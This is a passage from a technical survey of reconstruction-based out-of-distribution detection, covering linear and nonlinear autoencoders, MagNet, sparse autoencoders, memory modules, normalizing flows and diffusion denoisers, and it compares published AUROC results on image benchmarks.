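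Fang and colleagues present the combination of their two versions as the new state of the art. It has the lowest mean FPR95 in their comparison, but four rival methods and the Nyström version alone have a higher mean AUROC. The combination has the lowest FPR95 on iNaturalist (1.06%), SUN and Places. Its mean AUROC is lower because of Textures, where its AUROC of 78.08% is the lowest in the comparison, about nine points below the weaker of its two components, and its FPR95 of 56.38% is the highest. On the ResNet-50 with standard training, by contrast, the cosine and cosine-Gaussian kernels did better on Textures than on any other test set.

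## Autoencoders as detectors and reformers

With kernel PCA, the user chooses a kernel, which determines how the fitted surface can bend. An autoencoder learns its surface from the data instead. It is a neural network that compresses each input to a short code and rebuilds an approximation of the input from that code.

### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, describes two functions with a code between them. The encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ of $N$ numbers into a code $h = g(x)$ of $q$ numbers, and the decoder $f$ turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat x = f(h)$. If $q$ is smaller than $N$, the code is a bottleneck, which keeps the network from simply copying every possible input. Training adjusts both functions to minimise a reconstruction loss, most often the mean squared error:

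$$\mathcal{L} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - f(g(x_i))\rVert^2$$

A detector then scores a new input by its own reconstruction error, $\lVert x - f(g(x))\rVert$.

Michelucci's example uses handwritten digits of 784 pixels. Codes of 16 numbers give legible reconstructions, and codes of 64 give much better ones. With only 8 numbers, the autoencoder turns a 4 into a 9 and a 2 into something like a 3. Choosing the width of the bottleneck is much like choosing how many eigenvectors to keep. If it is too narrow, familiar inputs also have large reconstruction errors, and the detector needs a high threshold to accept them.

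### Linear autoencoders and PCA

If the encoder and decoder are linear, the autoencoder learns the principal subspace. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) proves this for networks with one hidden layer. Let the data have mean zero, and let the encoder be a $q \times N$ matrix $B$ and the decoder an $N \times q$ matrix $A$, so that $\hat x = ABx$.

Whatever $B$ is, the reconstruction lies in the span of the columns of $A$. The best reconstruction for a fixed $A$ is therefore the nearest point in that span, which the encoder $B = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$ produces. The loss is then the mean squared distance from the data to a $q$-dimensional subspace, and the subspace that minimises this distance is the principal subspace. At the minimum,

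$$A = U_qG, \qquad B = G^{-1}U_q^\top, \qquad AB = U_qU_q^\top$$

for some invertible $q \times q$ matrix $G$. The error on a new input is exactly its distance to the principal subspace, so the PCA residual is a special case of autoencoder error. (For data with a non-zero mean, either subtract the mean first or give the network bias terms.)

The matrix $G$ cancels in the product, so training does not determine it. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) describes this as learning the subspace but not the individual principal directions. The residual is the same for every invertible $G$, and so is Hotelling's T-squared if one computes it as the Mahalanobis distance of the code.

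Baldi and Hornik also showed that the loss has no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. In the earlier example, with variances of 100, 25 and 0.25 and a code of two numbers, keeping the first two directions gives a loss of 0.25, keeping the first and third gives 25, and keeping the last two gives 100. The solutions with losses of 25 and 100 are saddle points, where some small change of the weights lowers the loss. The lack of poor local minima is not obvious, since the problem is not convex. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) lists the belief that it is convex as a common misconception, and adds that local minima can return if the designer restricts which units connect to each other, as in convolutional layers.

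### What nonlinear layers add and remove

Nonlinear layers let the surface curve. In the earlier example of training points on a circle of radius 1, an encoder can output each point's angle, and a decoder can return the point on the circle at that angle. The autoencoder can then reconstruct each training point perfectly from one number.

The drawback is that the error may not equal the distance to the surface. Suppose a second encoder outputs $\theta + \pi(r-1)$ for a point at angle $\theta$ and distance $r$ from the centre. On the circle $r$ is 1, so the two encoders agree and both have zero loss. For the point $(2, 0)$, the first encoder gives the reconstruction $(1, 0)$ and an error of 1, which is the true distance. The second gives $(-1, 0)$ and an error of 3. Training on familiar data does not favour either encoder. It also does not prevent the decoder's surface from extending into regions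 without training data, where unfamiliar inputs can have small errors.

Training guarantees are also weaker for nonlinear autoencoders. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that linear networks of any depth have no poor local minima, although deeper ones have saddle points that are harder to escape. Baldi and Hornik thought the nonlinear case "more difficult", and neither their proof nor Kawaguchi's covers it.

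*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that is not among the leading directions of the covariance. Linear autoencoders miss this direction. Nonlinear ones can find it, but a good loss on held-out data does not reliably show that they have.

In the comparisons described earlier, a nonlinear autoencoder beat plain PCA on ResNet-50 features but lost to it on medical images.

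### Reconstructing the input or its features

An autoencoder can reconstruct either the raw input, such as the pixels of an image, or the features that a classifier computes from it. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues for reconstructing features. To reproduce an image, the autoencoder's code must hold many details that are irrelevant to whether the image is familiar, and it is hard to keep a code with that much capacity from representing unfamiliar images too. The classifier's features already leave out much of this detail.

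Zhou tested the change on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, starting from an existing image autoencoder and altering it step by step. The OOD images came from cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, and from iSUN, another scene dataset.

| What the autoencoder reconstructs | Error measure | AUROC, cropped LSUN | Mean AUROC, five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Plain length | 70.0% | 86.3% |
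| Feature | Plain length | 7.5% | 57.4% |
| Feature | Length divided by the feature's length | 98.1% | 96.5% |
| Feature, full method | Length divided by the feature's length | 99.0% | 98.6% |

Switching from images to features made the detector much worse at first. At 7.5% on cropped LSUN, the score was informative but reversed, usually rating OOD inputs as more normal than in-distribution ones. This happened because OOD features are shorter, which Guan and colleagues later found also weakens the PCA residual. Dividing by the feature's length accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

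Zhou takes the result as evidence that features are better reconstruction targets than images. That may well be true, but Zhou changed the target and then the error measure, and did not test the normalised error on images. It is therefore unclear how much of the 10-point gain over the image autoencoder comes from the features.

In the full method, the code consists of class scores. A linear layer computes the scores from the feature, softmax turns them into probabilities, and a separate decoder for each step reconstructs that step's input. The detector combines the two normalised reconstruction errors with the largest probability. An input is suspicious if its feature does not match its class scores in the usual way, an idea similar to looking for evidence in the null space.

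The method works best when the classifier is very confident on familiar images, so Zhou trained the classifiers without weight decay. This lowered the WideResNet's CIFAR-100 accuracy only from 78% to 77%. The other network tested, a DenseNet, fell from 77% to 72%, which is a lot of accuracy to lose for a better detector.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses image autoencoders to defend a classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Relying on the manifold hypothesis, Meng and Chen assumed that altered images usually lie off the manifold of normal ones. They trained the autoencoders only on normal images and left the classifier unchanged.

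It has two kinds of detector. One rejects an image if its reconstruction error is too large. The other runs the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction, and rejects the image if the two sets of class probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, differ too much. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

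Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how one distribution differs from another. This detector can catch an image with a small reconstruction error if reconstructing it changes the classifier's output. MagNet divides the logits by a temperature before comparing the probabilities, because otherwise a very confident classifier gives nearly the same probabilities for the image and its reconstruction.

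If no detector rejects the image, the reformer replaces it with its reconstruction, and the classifier labels that instead.

A two-dimensional example shows what each part does. Normal inputs lie on the horizontal axis, with class A to the left of zero and class B to the right. The classifier computes $x_1 + 2x_2$ and converts it to a probability of B with the logistic function. It classifies every normal input correctly because $x_2$ is zero on the axis, but it can be wrong off the axis. The autoencoder projects each input onto the axis, and the error detector rejects any input with a reconstruction error above 2.

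| Input | Error | Probability of B, original | Probability of B, reconstruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0), normal A | 0 | 12% | 12% | Labelled A |
| (−2, 1.2), slightly altered A | 1.2 | 60% | 12% | Repaired and labelled A |
| (−2, 5), heavily altered A | 5 | over 99.9% | 12% | Rejected |
| (3, 1.5), belongs to neither class | 1.5 | 99.8% | 95% | Accepted as B |

The reformer handles inputs near the manifold, and the detector handles those far from it. Meng and Chen observed this on CIFAR-10 using Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has an adjustable confidence level. Higher confidence requires larger changes to the image. As confidence rose, the reformer became less effective and the detectors became more effective. Overall accuracy dipped at intermediate confidence levels but stayed above 80%. Images in this range were too far from the manifold to repair reliably but too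 close to detect reliably.

The table shows Meng and Chen's main results. Of the three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the first limits the overall size of the change, the second limits the largest change to any pixel, and the third limits the number of changed pixels. With MagNet in place, Meng and Chen count an altered image as a success for the defense if MagNet either rejects it or labels it correctly.

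| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, overall size | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, largest change | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, number of pixels | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

On normal images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

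These results are for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the autoencoders. When Meng and Chen tested a reformer on its own against an attacker who knew it, accuracy fell to nearly zero. They suggested training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each use. With eight, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what the defence would achieve if it failed whenever the attacker guessed the right autoencoder (one time in eight) and was about 93% accurate otherwise. Later in 2017, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* reported that stronger attacks defeat MagNet.

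### Detection is not repair

The last row of the two-dimensional example matters most for OOD detection. The input belongs to neither class, but its error is below the threshold, so the reformer moves it onto the axis, where it looks like an ordinary member of B. The second detector also misses it because the classifier is confident in B both before and after the move. The reformer can restore an altered image of a known class because a correct answer lies nearby, but no answer on the manifold is correct for an image of an unknown class.

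Zhou's analysis explains why the same behaviour can help a detector and harm a reformer. If the code of an unfamiliar image falls among the codes of familiar ones, the decoder produces a familiar-looking image. A detector can flag the input because it differs greatly from its reconstruction. But a reformer passes the reconstruction on to the classifier, which then receives a plausible image of something else. Michelucci's narrow autoencoder made this kind of error even on a familiar digit, turning a 4 into a 9.

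Meng and Chen's attack tests used only altered images of known classes, so the success rates are not evidence about unknown classes. Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder is also better suited to small alterations than to unknown classes. It has no pooling, and its hidden layers hold as many numbers as the image does, so it has no bottleneck. Instead, Meng and Chen added slight noise to the training images and trained the network to remove it. Such a network may learn to smooth away small disturbances without learning much about what a familiar object looks like.

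### Autoencoders on the activations of larger models

Recent work on language models mostly uses sparse autoencoders, whose codes are longer than the activation vectors they describe. Instead of a bottleneck, a training penalty or a fixed limit on the number of active entries constrains the code by keeping most of it at zero. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because the few active entries often correspond to recognisable concepts.

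Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, built a score for unfamiliar text from such an autoencoder. They call it an energy score, but it is unrelated to the one computed from logits. For an activation vector $x$ with code $h$ and reconstruction $\hat x$, it is

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i h_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

where $s$ is the median squared error on training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples in which entry $i$ is active. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty for rare concepts. An entry that is active in 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, one that is active in half of them has a weight of zero, and a more common one lowers the score.

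They tested it on a small language model that they trained on simple stories without typing errors, so misspelled text was new to it. The mean score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 for the same text with typos in half of the words. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training data. The 8% rise in the mean is a real effect, but how well a threshold would work depends on the spread of the scores. The means also combine both terms, so they do not show how much reconstruction error contributes. At the 20% level, the score correlated at less than 0.09 with both Mahalanobis distance and entropy, so it at least measures something different.

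*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) trains sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the activations of image classifiers but does not use the reconstruction error. Its method, SAID, measures the cosine similarity between a new image's code and the average code of its predicted class, then averages this similarity over several layers. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data and a ViT-B/16 as the classifier, SAID's mean AUROC over eight test sets of unfamiliar classes was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for Mahalanobis distance, 89.3% for ViM and 87.4% for kNN. On a ResNet-50 it was 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for ViM.

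Three of the eight test sets contain handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and medical images from COVID-19 patients, which look nothing like ImageNet. On the other five, SAID's mean is 88.9% with the ViT, 1.4 points ahead of the best rival, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. With the ResNet-50 it is 84.0%, slightly below the 84.3% achieved by using the largest logit as the score. Some of the lead on the ViT may also come from using several layers, since Karmacharya and colleagues found that adding layers improved kNN even more than it improved SAID. They did not compare SAID with the reconstruction error of the same autoencoders, which would have shown whether they were right to ignore that error.

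The code alone may leave out useful evidence. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training for reconstruction does not guarantee how the code behaves on unfamiliar data. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, a linear classifier using the original representation reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.998. The best combinations of sparse code entries reached 0.897 for one type of autoencoder and 0.752 for another. The comparison is not quite fair because the linear classifier had more supervision, but a gap this large suggests that the codes make some of the information harder to use. A detector that scores only the code ignores the reconstruction error, which contains whatever the decoder cannot recover from the code.

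## Why autoencoders can reconstruct inputs they have never seen

Detectors based on reconstruction error assume that a model trained only on normal data will reconstruct other data badly. Training does not ensure this, because it minimizes the error only on the training inputs. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, looked for the worst failure of this assumption, a point far from all the training data with a reconstruction error no larger than the smallest training error. A threshold low enough to reject such a point would also reject the whole training set.

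PCA and linear autoencoders perfectly reconstruct every point in the principal subspace, however far it lies from the training data, so there are always some out-of-distribution inputs with zero reconstruction error.

### Distant points in nonlinear networks

Many modern autoencoders use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Bouman and Heskes consider normal data that lie exactly on the diagonal of a plane. Suppose the training points run from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 3)$, and the autoencoder is

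$$h = \max(0,\; x_1+x_2), \qquad \hat x = (h/2,\; h/2)$$

| Point | Code | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), normal | 4 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (2, 2.4), normal with a little noise | 4.4 | (2.2, 2.2) | 0.28 |
| (1000, 1000) | 2000 | (1000, 1000) | 0 |
| (−5, −5) | 0 | (0, 0) | 7.07 |

The point $(1000, 1000)$ has a smaller reconstruction error than a slightly noisy normal point. The nonlinearity prevents the same failure only on the negative side.

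Larger ReLU networks can behave similarly far from the data. Along any straight line outwards, each unit eventually stays either on or off, and from there the whole autoencoder is linear, $\hat x = \Gamma x + c$, for some matrix $\Gamma$ and vector $c$. At a distance $t$ in the direction of a unit vector $d$, the error is

$$\lVert t\,(\Gamma - I)\,d + c \rVert$$

The error stays bounded only if $\Gamma d = d$. A trained network will rarely satisfy this exactly, but it may come close. If $\Gamma d = 0.98\,d$ and $c$ is zero, the error at a distance of 100 is only 2.

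Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders to compress two-dimensional data to a single number. With ReLU units and a single round cluster, the autoencoders reconstructed points in a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the area the data occupied. With two clusters, there was also a low-error region between them.

Sigmoid units did better than ReLU units. With one cluster, the low-error region ended near the outermost training points. With two, a band of low error still ran between the clusters, although every point in it had an error at least as high as the lowest training error. Bouman and Heskes link the difference to smoothness, since ReLU has a kink. Saturation seems a better explanation. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1, so the reconstructions stay in a bounded region and a sufficiently distant input must have a large error. Softplus,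 a smooth version of ReLU, is almost linear for large inputs, so it would probably extrapolate as ReLU does.

For images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, again with a very narrow code, of two numbers. They searched the plane of possible codes for places where the decoder's output had a small reconstruction error. One lay outside the region of the training codes. The decoded image there resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the smallest error on any training image was 8.47. A network trained on 0 and 1 gave a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a training minimum of 1.61. (These figures must be sums over pixels, since a mean squared difference between pixel values from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1.)

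The size of the gap is somewhat misleading. The training errors are high because two numbers cannot encode the details of a real digit. The decoder produced the anomalous images, however, so they contain only details it can reproduce. The experiment proves that undetectable images exist, but a detector might rarely receive one unless an attacker is searching for them.

The failure is also erratic. It depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and low-error regions sometimes disappeared in one pass through the training data and returned in the next. One such region contained only slanted 1s, which are normal. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search their models for anomalies with low reconstruction error, using a grid search if the latent code has few dimensions and gradient-based optimisation if it has many.

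### Wide bottlenecks and unused codes

These failures occurred even with a narrow bottleneck. A wide bottleneck adds another, because the autoencoder can then come close to copying any input. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time, with ten different code lengths, and used the other nine digits as OOD data.

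They reasoned that an unfamiliar image may lie near the surface that the decoder can reach while its code lies far from every training code. They therefore added a distance between codes to the error:

$$S(x) = \frac{D_M(g(x))}{\sigma_M} + \frac{\ell(x)}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here $D_M(g(x))$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the code from the mean training code, $\ell(x)$ is the reconstruction loss, and $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are their standard deviations on held-out normal images. The two terms play the same roles as T-squared and SPE in process monitoring. The table lists AUROC for autoencoders trained on the digit 2.

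| Code length | Error alone | Error plus latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| 16 | 82.7% | 93.8% |
| 64 | 69.6% | 93.7% |
| 256 | 69.9% | 78.7% |
| 798 | 65.2% | 59.9% |

Lengthening the code from 4 to 64 numbers lowers the score from reconstruction error alone by 20 points, while the combined score stays above 91%. The main benefit of adding the latent distance is therefore that code length matters much less, until the code gets too long. The decline after that may come from the network's design. If each pooling step halves the image's sides, as the matching decoder suggests, only 98 numbers reach the code layer. A longer code would then contain many redundant entries, and its covariance matrix would be nearly impossible to invert reliably.

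Code length made little difference for autoencoders trained on the digit 1, where the reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of at least 99.8% at every length. When Denouden and colleagues used the code length at which the error alone worked best, adding the latent distance raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. The largest gain was for the digit 8, from 77.8% to 83.6%, but the AUROC for the digit 5 fell from 92.0% to 80.2%.

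Using a single Mahalanobis distance also means treating the training codes as one cluster. The mixture of 0 and 1 that Bouman and Heskes found is encoded where the two classes meet, probably close to the overall mean, so its latent distance would also be small.

A memory module restricts the codes directly. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, introduced MemAE, which learns a set of $M$ vectors $m_i$ during training and gives the decoder a mixture of them in place of the input's own code $h$:

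$$w_i = \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,m_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h,\,m_j)}}, \qquad \hat h = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i m_i$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the mixture always lies between the stored vectors. It can still fall in a gap between normal classes, particularly if it blends many vectors. With 100 stored vectors, even a perfect match gets a weight of at most 6.9% under this formula, because cosines range from −1 to 1. MemAE therefore sets small weights to zero and rescales the rest, and an extra training loss favours mixtures of few vectors.

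Gong and colleagues compared MemAE with the same autoencoder without a memory. When one class was normal and the others were anomalous, the memory raised the mean AUROC from 96.2% to 97.5% on MNIST and from 57.1% to 60.9% on CIFAR-10. On surveillance video of a pedestrian walkway, where vehicles and bicycles counted as anomalies, it raised the AUROC from 91.7% to 94.1%. An ordinary autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on its code reached 92.9% on the video, so about half of that gain did not require a memory. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) point out in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* that a memory also limits how well the model reconstructs unseen normal inputs.

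### Inputs simpler than the training data

An autoencoder trained on varied photographs learns to reproduce edges, colours and smooth areas, which are enough to reconstruct many simpler images. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN. Its AUROC was 3.2%, so the house numbers almost always had smaller reconstruction errors than the CIFAR-10 photographs. When they trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 99.4%.

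CIFAR-10 images have the larger reconstruction error whichever dataset the autoencoder was trained on. The score largely measures how complex an image is, so reversing its sign would fix detection for one training dataset but break it for the other.

Yoon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoder detected random noise perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.6% on uniform grey images. Zhou shows that an autoencoder without bias terms reconstructs an all-zero image exactly, whatever its training data. Zhou also shows that the reconstruction error has an upper limit roughly proportional to the input's norm, so inputs with small norms can only have small errors.

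The remedies for stray codes do little to solve the problem with simple images. Graham and colleagues tested these remedies and the diffusion method described below on the same pairs of datasets. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | Autoencoder | With latent distance | MemAE | Diffusion |
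|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.2% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 97.9% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 2.7% | 9.6% | 5.8% | 100% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 42.1% | 64.2% | 51.5% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 75.0% | 94.9% | 56.9% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 75.3% | 71.8% | 69.4% | 68.5% |

The latent distance helps considerably on two pairs, but neither it nor the memory fixes the poor results on SVHN. Graham and colleagues also tried other bottlenecks and memory sizes, but no single setting worked for every pair. A deeper MemAE with a larger memory reached 91.5% on FashionMNIST against MNIST but fell to 89.3% on SVHN against CIFAR-10.

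Yoon and colleagues address the cause in training. Their normalized autoencoder treats the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ as defining a probability density,

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-\ell(x)/T}}{\Omega}$$

where $T$ is a temperature and $\Omega$ makes the density integrate to one. Maximising the likelihood of the training data lowers their errors, as usual, but also raises the errors of samples drawn from the model. Those samples are images that the autoencoder currently reconstructs well, so the training finds unwanted reconstructions and suppresses them. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, AUROC rose from 0.6% to 96.3% on the grey images and from 17.5% to 92.0% on SVHN.

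Yoon and colleagues also held out each MNIST digit in turn as the anomaly. The detection score for a held-out 1, the simplest shape, rose from 13.1% with an ordinary autoencoder to 91.9% with their method, and the mean over all digits rose from 67.7% to 95.5%. The result depends on the sampler, which has to find the unwanted reconstructions before training can suppress them. Their sampler starts from images that the decoder can produce. With two standard samplers, the mean was only about 68%, roughly the same as for an ordinary autoencoder.

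### Flow-based error and typicality

A normalizing flow has no bottleneck at all. It is an invertible network that maps images to latent vectors of the same size, trained so that these vectors follow a standard normal distribution. In exact arithmetic, its reconstructions would always be perfect. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, use the rounding errors that arise on a real computer:

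$$\lVert x - f^{-1}(f(x)) \rVert \le L\,\lVert\delta_z\rVert + \lVert\delta_x\rVert$$

Here $f$ is the flow, $\delta_z$ and $\delta_x$ are the numerical errors of its two directions, and $L$ is the largest factor by which the inverse can stretch a small difference near that point. They argue that $L$ is large just off the surface of normal images, where the modelled density changes abruptly.

They then add a penalty for unusual latent vectors. A standard normal vector with $d$ entries almost always has a length close to $\sqrt d$, which is 55.4 for CIFAR-10. Before inverting the flow, the detector moves the latent vector $z$ towards that length by a distance of

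$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert z\rVert-\sqrt d}{\sqrt d}\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = 50$, the setting used for CIFAR-10, a vector of length 56 moves by about 0.005. A vector of length 63.9, the median length for one set of adversarial images, moves by 1.16, which increases its reconstruction error.

| Mean AUROC | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | 66.2% | 46.0% |
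| Length of the latent vector alone | 79.5% | 88.7% |
| Flow error | 94.9% | 79.9% |
| Flow error with the penalty | 96.3% | 97.4% |

The averages cover other image collections, adversarial images and noise. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the flow also corrects one strongly reversed result, raising AUROC on photographs of towers from 7.8% to 94.4%. However, the tests leave out SVHN and uniform images, which are the usual hard cases.

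The two parts of the score detect different kinds of input. With Tiny ImageNet as the training data, the flow error alone reached 46.7% on faces, and adding the penalty raised this to 95.6%. The latent length alone reached 97.5%, so the reconstruction contributed little there. On the weaker version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the latent length was close to chance at 51.9%, while the flow error reached 92.4%. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that their method would have difficulty detecting an input that lies on the surface of normal data and has a latent vector of typical length.

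### Diffusion models and the choice of error measure

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. A detector can use it to reconstruct an image by adding a moderate amount of noise and having the model remove it. The noise acts as the bottleneck because more noise leaves less information about the original, so one trained model offers a different bottleneck at each noise level. Graham and colleagues reconstruct each image from 100 noise levels. They measure each reconstruction's error in two ways, standardise the results using held-out ID images and average them.

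One measure of reconstruction error is the mean squared pixel error. The other, LPIPS, compares the features that a pretrained image network computes for the original and its reconstruction. Using both matters because they can give very different results. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the same diffusion reconstructions had an AUROC of 40.2% with pixel error and 98.5% with LPIPS. Pixel error depends heavily on fine texture, which CIFAR-10 photographs have more of, and little on whether the picture still shows the same thing.

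Most of the success on SVHN therefore comes from the error measure. Diffusion did help, since it scored far above the ordinary autoencoder's 3.2% even with pixel error, but Graham and colleagues did not score the autoencoder's reconstructions with LPIPS. Pixel error can also do better than LPIPS, as it did for SVHN against CelebA (99.7% versus 87.5%).

The method is also slow. With 100 noise levels, it runs the network 5,050 times per image. Using 25 levels cuts this to 1,225 runs and lowers AUROC by 0.6 points on average. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) avoids the computation needed to reconstruct pixels by applying diffusion to features from several layers, much as Zhou moved the ordinary autoencoder from images to features. The paper reports better accuracy and speed as a result.

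### Why an ideal denoiser can still fail

Better training would not remove the problem with pixel error. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that even the best possible denoiser for the ID data can reconstruct OOD images more accurately. At any noise level, the difference between the mean squared errors is

$$\text{error}_{\text{OOD}} - \text{error}_{\text{ID}} = (R_{\text{OOD}} - R_{\text{ID}}) + M$$

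$R_{\text{OOD}}$ and $R_{\text{ID}}$ are the errors that each kind of data would have with its own ideal denoiser, and $M$ is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD data. $M$ is never negative, but the term in brackets can outweigh it if the OOD images are much easier to denoise.

A one-dimensional version of their example has ID values at −1 and 1, equally common, and an OOD value at 0. Under heavy noise, a noisy input is almost equally likely to have come from either ID value, so the denoiser predicts a value near their average, which is the OOD value.

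| Standard deviation of the noise | Squared error, ID | Squared error, OOD | Remaining uncertainty, ID | Remaining uncertainty, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

The error is misleading under heavy noise and informative under light noise. The last two columns give the average variance of the possible clean values, as the ID denoiser would estimate it from the noisy input. This variance is higher for the OOD value in both rows, but only slightly under heavy noise.

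Javid and colleagues measured the terms of their formula for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the OOD data. $M$ offset only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage from being easier to denoise, so SVHN still had a lower pixel error than the in-distribution data.

For an ideal denoiser, the uncertainty that remains after denoising is proportional to how strongly the output responds to small changes in the noisy input. DUO measures this kind of response at an intermediate layer, where Javid and colleagues found a clearer signal than at the output. It perturbs the noisy image in 32 random directions, sums the strongest responses, and adds the result to the standardised reconstruction error. DUO uses only ID data to set the layer, the noise levels and the weights.

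The table compares it with Graham and colleagues' method, EigenScore, and the method from *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (2023). EigenScore estimates the remaining uncertainty at the output, while the inpainting method repeatedly masks parts of an image and fills them in. The mean covers all 12 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA.

| Method | Mean AUROC | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against CelebA | Seconds per image |
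|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | 77.1% | 82.1% | 56.9% | 59.5% | 190.85 |
| Reconstruction from many noise levels | 81.7% | 94.4% | 46.2% | 49.6% | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 83.8% | 81.0% | 64.2% | 42.7% | 9.48 |
| DUO | 89.7% | 98.6% | 65.7% | 54.4% | 0.28 |

DUO has the best mean of the methods Javid and colleagues compared, and it is more than 30 times faster than EigenScore. On larger images, with a model trained on human faces, DUO reached a mean of 99.9% against animal faces and microscope images.

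The remaining failures are mostly on data that resemble the training set or that a model trained on varied data has already learned to reconstruct. DUO is barely better than chance at telling faces from CIFAR-100. Its performance also still depends on the training set. It separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 87.6% when the model is trained on CIFAR-10, but only 65.7% when the model is trained on CIFAR-100.

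Anomalies in the training set are a separate problem, because an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct them. Bouman and Heskes cite four earlier studies in which this readily happened, but give no figures. In PCA, a small fraction of anomalies can be enough. If 1% of the training points lie 20 units away from the rest in the same new direction, they add a variance of about 4 along it. If that exceeds the variance of directions PCA already keeps, PCA will keep the new direction, and later anomalies of the same kind will leave no residual along it. Methods based on latent distances, memories, flows or diffusion models all treat the whole training set as normal, so none is designed to correct this.

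## Subspace scores against distance scores on benchmarks

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduce a detector, and the new detector usually scores best. Such results can fail to hold in other experiments. ViM had the best mean AUROC on every network in the 2022 experiments, but Fang and colleagues report that, for a ResNet-50 with standard training on ImageNet-1K, it reaches 96.74% on Textures and only 77.80% on Places. Its average of 85.83% is slightly below that of the energy score alone.

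| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 89.95% | 85.89% | 82.86% | 85.99% | 86.17% |
| ViM | 87.13% | 81.67% | 77.80% | 96.74% | 85.83% |
| kNN | 86.47% | 80.72% | 75.76% | 97.07% | 85.01% |
| PCA residual, normalised features | 83.41% | 79.93% | 73.83% | 98.29% | 83.86% |
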